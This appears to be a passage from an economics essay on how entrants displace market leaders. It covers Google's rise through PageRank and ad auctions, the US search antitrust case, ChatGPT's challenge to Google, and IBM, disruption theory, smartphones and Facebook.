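Page and Brin offered their technology to Excite for about $1 million or less, but Excite turned them down. In Steven Levy's book *In the Plex* (2011), one of their colleagues recalls that Excite's chief executive, George Bell, wanted search only 80% as good as other search engines', because good results would send visitors away. Bell's own explanation is that Page insisted on Excite replacing its own technology. Excite merged with an internet provider in 1999 and was bankrupt by 2001. AltaVista spent heavily on relaunching itself as a portal,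 and Yahoo bought its search results from outside suppliers.

Search was undervalued, but it was hardly a neglected sector. Millions of people used it every day, and several well-funded companies competed in it.

### How PageRank works

Page's idea was to treat a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and to give more weight to votes from pages that are themselves well supported. The formula is

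PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The factor d, usually 0.85, is the probability that an imaginary reader follows a random link instead of jumping to a random page. PR(p) is the fraction of time this reader spends on page p.

The score of each page depends on the scores of others, so the computer starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. Suppose the web consists of four pages about cattle. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. In the first round, page C gets

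0.15/4 + 0.85 × (0.25/2 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.569

| Page | Incoming links | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (from C) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.373 |
| B | 1 (from A) | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.196 |
| C | 3 (from A, B and D) | 0.25 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.394 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A scores almost twice as high as B, although each has one incoming link and a simple count would rank them equally. A's score is higher because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else, while B shares A's vote with C. Repeating the word "cattle" a thousand times on page D would not raise D's score, and D's link adds only about 0.03 to the score of C.

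### How much of the victory was the formula?

PageRank was simple in the sense used here, because it was published and took little computing power. Brin and Page could calculate scores for 26 million pages in a few hours on one medium-sized workstation. Users could see that its results were better, and it didn't need records of earlier users' clicks. But Stanford patented it and gave Google an exclusive licence, so rivals weren't free to copy it exactly.

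Google's competitors could still use the idea of ranking pages by their links. Jon Kleinberg developed another method for doing so while visiting IBM, at about the same time as Larry Page. Robin Li, an engineer in New Jersey, had built a link-based search engine called RankDex in 1996, before PageRank, and then worked for Infoseek, one of Google's competitors. By the early 2000s, several search engines used links in their rankings. PageRank gave Google a head start of a few years, which the company had to turn into a more lasting advantage.

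Google also had to keep copies of much of the web and search them in a fraction of a second, which cost more than calculating the scores. *Web Search for a Planet* (2003), by three Google engineers, describes a system of more than 15,000 ordinary PCs, with software that kept working when some of them broke. A rack of such machines with 176 processors cost about $278,000, whereas a conventional high-end server with eight processors cost about $758,000. This saving mattered a great deal because Google wanted to index billions of pages. A rival, Inktomi, had also built its system from many cheap computers, so this approach wasn't unique to Google either.

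Google also needed users to find it. Many came because friends recommended it, and in June 2000 Yahoo hired Google to supply the search results on its site, one of the most visited in the world. The deal paid a competitor money it could use to improve its technology, and made that competitor better known. Yahoo ended the deal in 2004, after buying Inktomi and building its own search engine, but by then it was too late to win back the lead.

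### Someone else's advertising auction

Google still needed a way to make money from visitors who left quickly. GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, had found one in 1998. It let advertisers bid for a place in the results of a particular search and pay only when someone clicked. If one searcher in ten clicks an ad at 50 cents a click, a page of results earns five cents on average, five times as much as in the banner example. Paid clicks gave companies a financial reason to build better search engines.

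Google adopted pay-per-click auctions in February 2002 and improved how they ranked ads. Overture put the highest bidder first, while Google also considered how often people clicked each ad. If an advertiser bids $1 and 1% of viewers click its ad, the bid is worth an average of one cent per showing. If another advertiser bids 40 cents and 5% of viewers click, its bid is worth two cents, so Google would put that ad first. Ranking ads this way also pushed irrelevant ones down the page.

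Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $440 million in 2002 and $1.47 billion in 2003, according to its 2004 annual report. Overture sued Google for patent infringement. In 2004, Google settled this and another dispute by giving Yahoo, which had bought Overture, 2.7 million shares, worth about $230 million at Google's IPO price.

Others had separately what Google combined. Kleinberg and Infoseek's Li had link analysis, Inktomi had cheap infrastructure, and Overture had the ad auction but sold its ads mostly through other companies' sites. It seems that PageRank got Google noticed, while infrastructure and advertising made it a business that could outspend its rivals. This suggests that a new entrant needs more than a better ranking method.

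### Why Bing couldn't repeat it

When Microsoft launched Bing in 2009, it had far more money than Google had in 1998, and it agreed that year to supply Yahoo's search results. Yet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2023 that Bing held about 3% of the market after more than a decade of effort, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in The Verge. Market shares vary by country and device, but Google is dominant across them. The US court that later ruled against Google found that its share of American searches had risen from 80% in 2009 to almost 90% in 2020.

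Scale explains part of this. Google could spread the cost of indexing the web over many more searches than Bing could, and more users brought it more advertisers. The Cliqz and Bing studies suggest that extra user data also helped somewhat. But Google cared about search, had no portal business to protect, and kept improving its results, so Bing never stood out to users as Google had when they first tried it.

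Google also paid to be the default search engine. In 2021 it spent $26.3 billion on such agreements with Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers. The court found that this was almost four times Google's other search-specific costs combined. About half of American searches went through defaults covered by the agreements.

Such deals are hard for a smaller rival to match. A witness at the trial revealed that Google gave Apple 36% of its advertising revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. A rival that earned half as much per search would have to give Apple 72% of its revenue from those searches to pay the same amount. It would keep 14% of what Google earned per search, while Google kept 64%.

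The effect of defaults is less clear. Bing gets about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but people who choose or keep Edge may differ from other users. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, hardly any Google users switched to Bing when asked to choose a search engine. Google evidently thought the defaults were worth tens of billions of dollars, perhaps partly because paying for them could prevent a company like Apple from building or backing a competitor.

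### The antitrust case

On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with it. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and had earned much of its success. The violation was its exclusive default agreements, which kept rivals from the users they needed to grow.

The US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In April 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT testified that the company would be interested in buying it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *OpenAI says it would be happy to scoop up Google's Chrome* that OpenAI had struggled to get its own search product to users.

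In his remedies decision of September 2025, Mehta let Google keep Chrome but banned exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and the Gemini chatbot. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, though a later order limited such deals to one year. Mehta attributed his restraint partly to generative AI, since companies such as OpenAI were already better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search engine had been for years.

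Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling and bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. The states among them warn that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

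The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies. Google complains that the enforcers' proposals go further than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. It is therefore too early to tell whether the remedies will help anyone overtake Google.

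### Search engines that won one language

Three companies beat Google in large national markets. They are the closest examples in this history of entrants winning a segment that the leader served badly.

Yandex launched in Russia in 1997, a year before Google was founded. Russian nouns change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a search for *korova* (cow) should also find pages containing *korovy* and *korovu*. Yandex handled this well from the start, and Google took years to match it.

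In South Korea, Naver had few useful Korean pages to search. In 2002 it started a service where users answered one another's questions, and it kept much of this material out of Google's index. Naver was creating content as well as searching it, so a rival would have needed more than a better ranking formula to beat it.

Li left Infoseek and co-founded Baidu in 2000. Baidu knew the Chinese market well and was already ahead when Google opened a censored Chinese site in 2006. Google still had about a third of the market in 2009. The next year it stopped censoring its results after a cyberattack and moved the service to Hong Kong, and China later blocked it altogether. Baidu had earned its lead, but the government's restrictions on Google contributed a lot to the near-monopoly that followed.

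Regulation helped Yandex too. A 2017 settlement with Russia's competition authority required Google to let Android users choose their search engine. Yandex's share of searches on Android phones rose from well under half to about half by the end of 2018. Defaults seem to matter more when users already know a rival they like, which would explain why a similar choice did little for Bing in the experiment with American users.

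Yandex, Baidu and Naver did not overtake Google worldwide. Baidu opened a Japanese search engine in 2008 and closed it in 2015, and Naver also failed in Japan. Yandex's advantage was in Russian grammar, Naver's was in Korean questions and answers, and Baidu's was access to the Chinese market. These advantages did not help people searching in Japanese or English, who were better served by Google's larger index and greater resources. The three companies could use revenue from their home markets to pay for expansion, but Google earned more and could outspend them.

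### ChatGPT enters search

Google's researchers developed the transformer, but OpenAI was the first to make a hugely popular chatbot with it. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, says it was surprising how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was in November 2022, and that people embraced it anyway. He still thinks it would have been wrong for Google to rush out something similar (Smith, 2026, *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*). Google had judged the chatbot by the standards of a search engine, while users valued it for things a search engine couldn't do.

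ChatGPT at first answered from what it had learned in training. OpenAI added web search on October 31, 2024. Axios' *OpenAI's new search engine sets off sparks of change* (2024) described search as a business worth more than $200 billion a year, most of it Google's. OpenAI entered this market with a frontier model and a huge existing audience, so its route has little in common with that of a newcomer applying a cheap method in an overlooked industry.

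Two years later, on November 2, 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that the number of "search-like queries" on ChatGPT had reached about one-fifth of Google's. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a journalist who puts Bing's share of the search market at about 5%, so if Fry is right, ChatGPT has passed Bing. Microsoft may not mind much, because OpenAI's search probably relies heavily on Bing as well as its own index, according to 凤凰网.

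The figure is hard to check. Fry said a search is any question for which ChatGPT looks at the web, but ChatGPT often does so without being asked. Fry also described searches more loosely as anything people would once have taken to a traditional search engine. OpenAI didn't say where it got its number for Google.

Outside estimates are lower. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) cites estimates of 7.5% from seoClarity and 12% from Ahrefs, both marketing companies. Ahrefs started with 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day and 13.7 billion Google searches, a ratio of 18%, and then excluded prompts that don't resemble a search, such as requests for code.

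However, the Ahrefs estimate uses ChatGPT's volume from July 2025, when about 700 million people used it each week. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion. If search-like prompts grew in proportion to users and Google's volume stayed the same, the 12% would now be about 21%. Google says its volume has grown, which would lower that figure. Fry's claim is therefore plausible but may well be too high. *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026) covers Similarweb data that point to a smaller share, with search about five times the size of all AI chatbots combined.

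Even perfect counts wouldn't settle the matter, since one long chatbot conversation can replace six short searches or none. Southern (2026) writes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that one regular report on AI usage has dropped its comparison with search engines as unreliable.

### Do people leave Google?

The web analytics company Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in September 2025, and the share was the same in May 2026. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* concludes that people are starting to use chatbots without giving up search.

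The overlap figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* points out that somebody who asks ChatGPT about everything except shop opening hours still counts as a Google user. Nearly everyone online uses Google occasionally, so the overlap could stay at 95% while Google lost most of its searches. Similarweb acknowledges that it can't see which queries have moved.

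In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked desktop computer use in 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025. When households started using ChatGPT, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly. Between 20 and 30 weeks after they started, their searches were down, relative to households that hadn't yet adopted ChatGPT, by about 39% of the earlier average.

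But households choose when to start using ChatGPT, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. A student who finishes a thesis, for example, might search less anyway. So the researchers also studied what happened after February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Existing users who gained the feature used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable overall change compared with those of people who had used Gemini. The only households that cut back were those that had searched relatively little before. They made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36%.

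The second test gives stronger evidence about the search feature, but it can't measure the searches people had already given up when they first got a chatbot. Together, the results suggest that ChatGPT replaces some searches for some people, but that Google keeps almost all of its users. The data end before Google's own AI answers reached their current scale.

### What the competition costs Google

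Google's search revenue is a firmer guide than usage estimates because its parent company, Alphabet, reports it every quarter. It grew 17% from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2025 (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*), 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 12% in the third. Revenue was about $63.3 billion in both the second and third quarters.

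The company's filing shows that paid clicks rose by 8% and the price of each click by 4%, which together account for the 12% growth (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Clicks rose by 11% over the first nine months of the year.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the past five years. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the slowdown, that ChatGPT has started taking Google's customers. Another executive, Philipp Schindler, blamed part of the slowdown on AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers like a chatbot and earns less from advertising. Neither gave figures for how many searches had moved to AI Mode or how much revenue this cost.

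If they are right, Google is giving users better answers even though it earns less by doing so, which Excite was unwilling to do. ChatGPT can put pressure on Google's profits this way without taking a large share of searches. OpenAI's advertising brings in a little over $1 billion a year at its current rate, less than half a percent of what Google's search business earns.

### Google catches up in chatbots

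OpenAI is the early leader in chatbots, and Google is the follower. Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared an eight-week "code red" and told staff to focus on the main products. Similarweb estimates that the Gemini app grew from 401 million monthly users in June 2025 to 716 million in May 2026. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from about 76% to 53% in roughly a year. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had less than half the market by June.

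ChatGPT gained users while its share fell, because the whole market was growing. It is also still well ahead on other measures. Google says Gemini has a billion monthly users, fewer than ChatGPT has in a week. *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026) found that 95% of people who arrived at a website from an AI assistant in August 2026 came from ChatGPT and fewer than 3% from Gemini. Those shares partly depend on how often each assistant shows links and how often people click them, so they are a poor measure of how much people use each assistant.

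Unlike the portals in 1998, Google had its own frontier model, profits to pay for it, and billions of people already using its search engine, browser and phones. It has also lost some of its researchers. *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left for OpenAI in June 2026. But Google's recovery shows that an incumbent can be dangerous to newcomers even when it responds late.

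### When displacement worked

Google overtook the portals when they had a financial reason to hold back better search. ChatGPT got its start while Google was reluctant to release a product that made things up. Yandex and Naver did something Google hadn't yet learned to do. Bing had money, engineers and decent results but didn't overtake Google, which was already trying as hard as it could. A leader's lack of interest seems to have mattered more than an entrant's resources, at least at first.

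The improvement also had to be large enough for people to notice on their first visit. People could see right away that ChatGPT could write a letter, which AltaVista couldn't do, whereas it took a two-week trial to win some Google users over to Bing.

Successful entrants then reached users through channels the leader didn't control or had failed to protect. Yahoo put Google's results on its own pages, and anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser. Google later spent billions to keep rivals from getting the kind of help Yahoo had given it. Finally, the winners found enough money to grow before the incumbents reacted. Google had advertising revenue within four years, while OpenAI has depended on investors and subscriptions.

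An entrant in dairy forecasting could meet the first two conditions, since the AI leaders pay little attention to dairies and a farmer might easily recognize a good forecast. But Google competed with AltaVista and Yahoo for the same users from its first day, rather than using success in a neglected industry to enter search. Yandex, Naver and Baidu did grow in segments that Google served badly, but they are still mostly confined to them.

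## Entry from segments the leader does not serve: computers, phones and social networks

For an entrant that starts in a neglected sector, the history of computers is more encouraging than the history of search engines. For decades nobody could take IBM's large business customers by competing for them directly. The companies that finally won those customers had grown by selling smaller machines to scientists, engineers and hobbyists. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called this route "indirect entry" in 1999.

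### How small computers reached IBM's customers

In the 1950s, office-equipment makers, electronics companies and start-ups competed to sell computers to large organisations, and IBM won. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, largely credit its sales force, which taught customers to use the machines and reported back on what they needed. In 1964 IBM launched the System/360, a family of large computers, or mainframes, that ran the same programs. A bank could then keep its software when it bought a bigger IBM machine, but had to rewrite it if it switched to another maker.

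Direct challenges to IBM failed. General Electric gave up on computers in 1970 and RCA in 1971. Amdahl and Fujitsu did better by building machines that ran IBM's software, but this left IBM in control of the standard. During the 1970s customers complained that IBM was expensive and slow to adopt new technology, but most kept buying from it.

Meanwhile, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and others were selling minicomputers to laboratories and engineers, who didn't need IBM's costly support. These buyers had smaller budgets than banks, but they spent enough to pay for steady improvements to the machines. The microprocessor then led to two more kinds of small computer, workstations for engineers and personal computers (PCs) for hobbyists.

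Minicomputers next spread to offices that IBM served badly. Mainframes came with so much service that only large organisations could afford them. In 1977 DEC launched the VAX, a more powerful minicomputer that sold well to smaller firms and to single divisions of large ones. Customers could buy the hardware from one company and the software from another, so each supplier had to keep improving its own part. Oracle sold a relational database, which lets users combine records from different tables, before IBM did.

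By the early 1990s these machines could do a mainframe's work, and business software was available for them. IBM's large customers now had a choice of suppliers, about 15 years after they had begun to want one. IBM had been the most profitable company in the world for most of the 1980s.

### What indirect entry requires

The entrant can grow only if the leader leaves some customers unserved. These customers can be worth less than the leader's, but they must spend enough to pay for years of development. What the entrant builds for them must also be useful to the leader's customers. Scientists and banks wanted different things from a computer, but both benefited from faster processors and better databases.

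The entrant also has to improve faster than the leader. If the leader's product is G times as good at the start, and the leader's and entrant's products improve by factors of g_L and g_E each year, the entrant catches up after

ln(G) / ln(g_E/g_L) years

Suppose the leader's product is four times as good as an entrant's and improves by 20% a year. If the entrant's product improves by 40% a year, it catches up in nine years. At 25% it takes 34 years, and at 20% it never catches up. IBM's rivals had an advantage in how fast they could improve, because IBM had to keep each new mainframe compatible with its customers' old programs.

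### Reasons to delay and reasons to hurry

IBM could see these machines coming, so it is not obvious why it didn't make better ones. Economists have two opposing theories about how eager an incumbent should be to adopt a new product. The table gives invented yearly profits for a market with one incumbent and one possible entrant.

| Who sells the new product | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
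|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 million | $0 |
| Only the incumbent | $130 million | $0 |
| Only the entrant | $40 million | $60 million |
| Both | $55 million | $35 million |

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a new product partly replaces what a monopolist already sells. In the example, an incumbent that feels safe would gain only $30 million from the new product, while an entrant would gain $60 million. This replacement effect makes the incumbent less eager to innovate.

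Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the incumbent should compare its profit with what it would earn after a rival had entered. If moving first keeps the entrant out, the incumbent earns $130 million instead of $40 million, a gain of $90 million, so it should outspend the entrant to move first. But this pre-emption argument fails if the entrant will enter anyway, because the new product then raises the incumbent's profit only from $40 million to $55 million.

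An AI company has no dairy business to lose, so the replacement effect can't explain why it ignores dairy farms. The effect could matter where a cheap, specialised model would take customers from the company's own expensive general one.

### Which motive was stronger in disk drives

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured both effects among makers of hard disk drives. As computers shrank, the diameter of their disks fell from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Only about half of the incumbents made the next size, and those that did so were about two years behind the entrants.

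Igami modelled the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, both used in desktop PCs. Each year, every company in the model decides whether to stay as it is, quit or adopt the new size, taking into account its rivals' likely decisions. Igami estimated the model from industry records for 1981–1998, then reran it, changing one influence at a time. The results below come from Igami's 2013 working paper. The gap is the average difference between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drives.

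| Version of the model | Gap between entrants and incumbents |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 points |
| Incumbents ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 points |
| Companies ignore their effect on rivals | 16.5 points |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same to adopt | 51.7 points |

As the two theories predicted, fear of losing old sales slowed incumbents down and the wish to pre-empt rivals sped them up. The first effect, known as the replacement effect, was stronger, so incumbents fell behind. In the published version, the replacement effect explains at least 57% of the gap.

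High costs don't seem to have held the incumbents back, because adopting the new size cost them less than half of what it cost entrants. But an entrant's cost included setting up a company that it could later sell. Excluding what they could recover, entrants may have spent less than incumbents to innovate.

The model assumes that every company correctly foresaw demand and production costs. It therefore shows that sensible managers could have fallen behind without misjudging the market, but not whether real managers misjudged it.

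### Why a separate division may not help

Consultants often advise a threatened company to set up a unit that can behave like a start-up. IBM and Microsoft both did so, and both later put the unit back under the control of the old business. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, attribute this to assets that the old and new businesses can't avoid sharing, such as a credit rating. One small unit effectively destroyed the insurer AIG because the company's profitable divisions couldn't borrow until that unit was gone.

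Reputation can cause the same problem. IBM responded to the VAX with the 4300, which was partly compatible with IBM's mainframes and priced between the VAX and a mainframe. These compromises avoided conflict within IBM, but most buyers chose a competitor.

IBM's managers learned from this. For the PC, they let a group in Boca Raton, Florida, ignore the company's usual procedures and report directly to the chief executive. The group bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, and it gave outsiders the information they needed to make software and add-ons. Corporate buyers trusted IBM's name, and the PC business grew to $4 billion. On its own, it would have been the world's third-largest computer company.

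The PC's success brought it into conflict with IBM's mainframe business. When mainframe customers bought PCs and found faults in them, they began to doubt the quality of IBM's other products. PC buyers wanted fast releases and open standards, whereas mainframe buyers wanted reliability and long consultation. The mainframe managers also hoped a proprietary PC would help sell mainframes. IBM gave the mainframe business control and lost the power to set the PC standard.

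Microsoft's internet group grew to more than 4,000 people after Netscape's browser became popular. Some of its staff thought programs would soon run on the web instead of on Windows. The Windows managers wanted a browser that strengthened Windows, because one based on open standards would have made it easier for users to leave, and the company sided with them. Microsoft beat Netscape but then played only a small part in the new internet businesses.

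Bresnahan and colleagues don't think either company was badly managed. The old businesses were extremely profitable, and protecting them may have been the right decision at the time. If so, even a very capable leader may respond slowly to an entrant. It's unclear how often this happens, because both histories are of companies that struggled. Shared assets can also help an incumbent, as IBM's name did when it first sold PCs and as Google's browser and phones did when it caught up in chatbots.

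In 2010 Bresnahan and Yin expected Microsoft to face indirect entry too, perhaps from consumer technologies such as the iPhone, search engines and social networks. Sixteen years later, Windows is still the usual system on office computers. Bresnahan and Yin also wrote that only Microsoft could still hope to supply the dominant browser, but Google's Chrome overtook Microsoft's browser about two years later. Chrome fits their theory better than their forecast, because Google could advertise it on a search page that Microsoft didn't control. But indirect entry seems much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

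### Christensen's theory of disruption

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered a more general explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Good managers listen to their best customers and keep improving the product for them. In time the product becomes better than most people need. An entrant then sells something worse by the usual measures but cheaper, simpler or more convenient.

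In low-end disruption, the entrant starts with the incumbent's least demanding customers. In new-market disruption, it starts with people who weren't buying such products. The incumbent doesn't fight for either group because neither is very profitable. The entrant's product improves until ordinary customers find it good enough, and by then the incumbent is at risk of losing them.

Under this theory, an entrant can win without matching the leader's product, because it only has to match what customers need. The formula for indirect entry still works if g_L stands for the growth rate of those needs. Suppose the entrant's product starts at a quarter of what customers need and improves by 20% a year, as fast as the leader's. If needs grow by 5% a year, the entrant's product is good enough after about ten years, although the leader's is still four times as good. If needs grow by 15% a year, the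 entrant takes 33 years to meet them.

A follower selling cheaper AI would therefore do well if customers soon had all the capability they could use, but badly if they kept finding uses for more.

### Testing the theory on its own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had presented as disruptions and interviewed about 80 experts, mostly academics and writers of industry histories. They didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview, to avoid leading the experts.

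| Element of the theory | Cases where experts found it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The products went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents struggled as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

Seven of the 77 cases contained all four elements, hardly more than the four or five expected by chance if the elements were unrelated. Amazon and Salesforce were among the cases that fitted well.

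The idea that products outgrow customers' needs had the least support. When King and Baatartogtokh asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed before less invasive methods arrived, one doctor wondered what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" Computer users also kept finding uses for faster machines.

King and Baatartogtokh found more ordinary explanations for many of the upsets. In at least 40% of cases, large-scale production had become more profitable, so a few big companies, new or old, took over. In at least 30%, a new opportunity had attracted so many entrants that one of them was likely to find the best business model. If one incumbent and 19 start-ups have equal chances, there is a 95% chance that a start-up wins, though each one has only a 5% chance. Some company may therefore overtake the AI leaders even if nearly every company that tries fails.

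The theory has also made some bad predictions. Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray scanners improved and ultrasound remained a specialised tool. Christensen had earlier warned drive makers that 1.8-inch drives would overtake 2.5-inch drives, but the industry eventually stopped making the 1.8-inch size.

Christensen blamed the lack of statistical support for his theory on crude measurements. He argued that detailed case histories supported the theory in one industry after another, and King and Baatartogtokh chose their method in response to this defence. Others had already objected to the case histories. In 2014 the historian Jill Lepore checked some of them for The New Yorker and found them weak, as Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* recounts.

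Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) makes a fairer complaint, that the 77-case test applies the theory very literally. An entrant could still rise from the bottom of a market where no product exceeded its customers' needs. Whether an incumbent "could have responded" is also a matter of opinion, even for an expert. The test weakens the claim that disruption follows a predictable course much more than it weakens the modest warning that incumbents sometimes ignore small rivals until it is too late.

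### Phones

In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones, and BlackBerry led among business users. Within about six years, both had lost the market to Apple's iPhone and phones running Google's Android.

BlackBerry's phones had keyboards, sent email securely and used little data, but consumers wanted large touchscreens and the full web. In *Mobile Computing*, Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that BlackBerry had the technical ability and the managers to make such phones, and it did release new models and open an app store. But its customers and software developers relied on its commitment to business users, which made it hard to attract developers of consumer apps. Bresnahan and Greenstein see this as another case of an asset that the old and new businesses had to share.

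Apple entered the phone market from computers and music players, bringing an operating system based on the Mac's and millions of customers who already bought songs from its iTunes store. Google bought the start-up behind Android in 2005 and let phone makers use and modify the software freely, while Apple tightly controlled its own phones and app store. Bresnahan and Greenstein think Google's speed mattered as much as its openness, because a longer delay might have let Apple attract so many users and developers that a second entrant could not catch up.

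This was only partly indirect entry. BlackBerry had paid little attention to consumers, but Nokia sold phones to them all over the world. Both winners were also large companies already. Apple had revenue of about $19 billion in 2006, and Google had more than $10 billion. Their success shows that strength in one market can carry over to another, but they had built that strength in large, profitable markets.

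The iPhone was also a difficult case for Christensen. In 2007 he saw it as an improvement on existing phones, so by his theory the phone makers would fight back and Apple would probably fail. He later decided that it was disruptive to PCs rather than to other phones, as King noted in an article for EIX, a website about entrepreneurship. The new label may be reasonable, but a theory is hard to test if its author can reclassify a case once the result is known.

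### MySpace and Facebook

Facebook is a much better example for a small entrant. Mark Zuckerberg launched it at Harvard in February 2004, when MySpace was already spreading among the general public. Facebook added other colleges, then high schools, and opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. By 2008 it had passed MySpace worldwide.

Most people on a social network care mainly about the members they know, so network effects protected MySpace less than one would expect from its size. Suppose a student has 100 friends, 80 of them at the same college. If those 80 join Facebook and only 30 of the 100 use MySpace, Facebook is more useful to that student, even if MySpace has a hundred times as many members overall. Facebook could therefore win students over one campus at a time.

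Nearly everything Facebook built for students was useful to other people too. Students also kept their lists of friends when they graduated, and their families and colleagues had a reason to join. MySpace had student members as well, so it served the college segment poorly rather than ignoring it.

Facebook had an easier task than a farm-forecasting company that wants to build a frontier model. It offered the public the same kind of product it had offered students, and didn't need a technical breakthrough to do so. Investors also paid for much of its growth before it made a profit.

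### The trouble with famous upsets

| Leader | Where the entrants started | What carried over | Who won | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in large-business computing | Scientific and engineering computers | Processors, operating systems, databases | Several server makers, with IBM still a large supplier | About 15 years from the VAX, and over 25 from the first successful minicomputers |
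| Microsoft in office PCs | Phones and consumer web services | Browsers, apps, online services | Windows still leads | Unfinished 16 years after the forecast |
| Nokia and BlackBerry in smartphones | Computers and music players (Apple), web search (Google) | Software, existing customers, money | Apple and Google | About 6 years from the iPhone's launch |
| MySpace in social networks | American colleges | The website and its users' friendships | Facebook | About 4 years |

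Three of these four cases are well known because the leader lost. They are open to the same survivor bias as the early surveys of pioneers, because none of the histories counts the niche companies that tried to enter a leader's market and failed. Without success rates for both companies that started in a niche and companies that attacked the leader directly, we can't tell whether starting in a niche improves a company's chances.

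A technology can succeed even as the companies that developed it fail. DEC did more than almost anyone to bring small computers into IBM's market, but workstations and PCs then took its customers, and the PC maker Compaq bought it in 1998. An investor who correctly predicted in 1977 that minicomputers would end IBM's dominance could still have lost money on DEC.

Christensen's original evidence has a similar weakness. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, he recalls a friend advising him to study disk drives because their makers come and go as quickly as fruit flies. The industry gave him many upsets to examine, but he acknowledged that hardly any other industry changes so fast.

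The 77 cases came from Christensen's own books, and King notes in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that such a sample should favour the theory. Yet the experts thought the incumbents had avoided serious trouble in 29 of them. Incumbents presumably do even better against challengers that are not covered in books.

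## Simple machine learning in neglected industries

DEC could challenge IBM because scientists and engineers paid for its computers while it improved them. An AI company that starts in a neglected industry also needs customers who can pay for its growth. Whether factories, farms and hospitals could be those customers depends on how well cheap methods work there and why so few companies already sell them.

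When Andrew Ng made his case in 2019, he named health care alongside manufacturing and farming. He suggested that a farming company could put sensors on its equipment and use the data to raise crop yields. But deep learning, the family of methods behind today's frontier models, usually needed far more data than a farm has, so such companies might have to invent methods that learn from little data. Vanian pointed out that Ng had an interest in the argument because his new company, Landing AI, sold this kind of help. Ng also called it a myth that start-ups always win, and expected established companies to adopt AI much as Apple and FedEx had adopted the internet.

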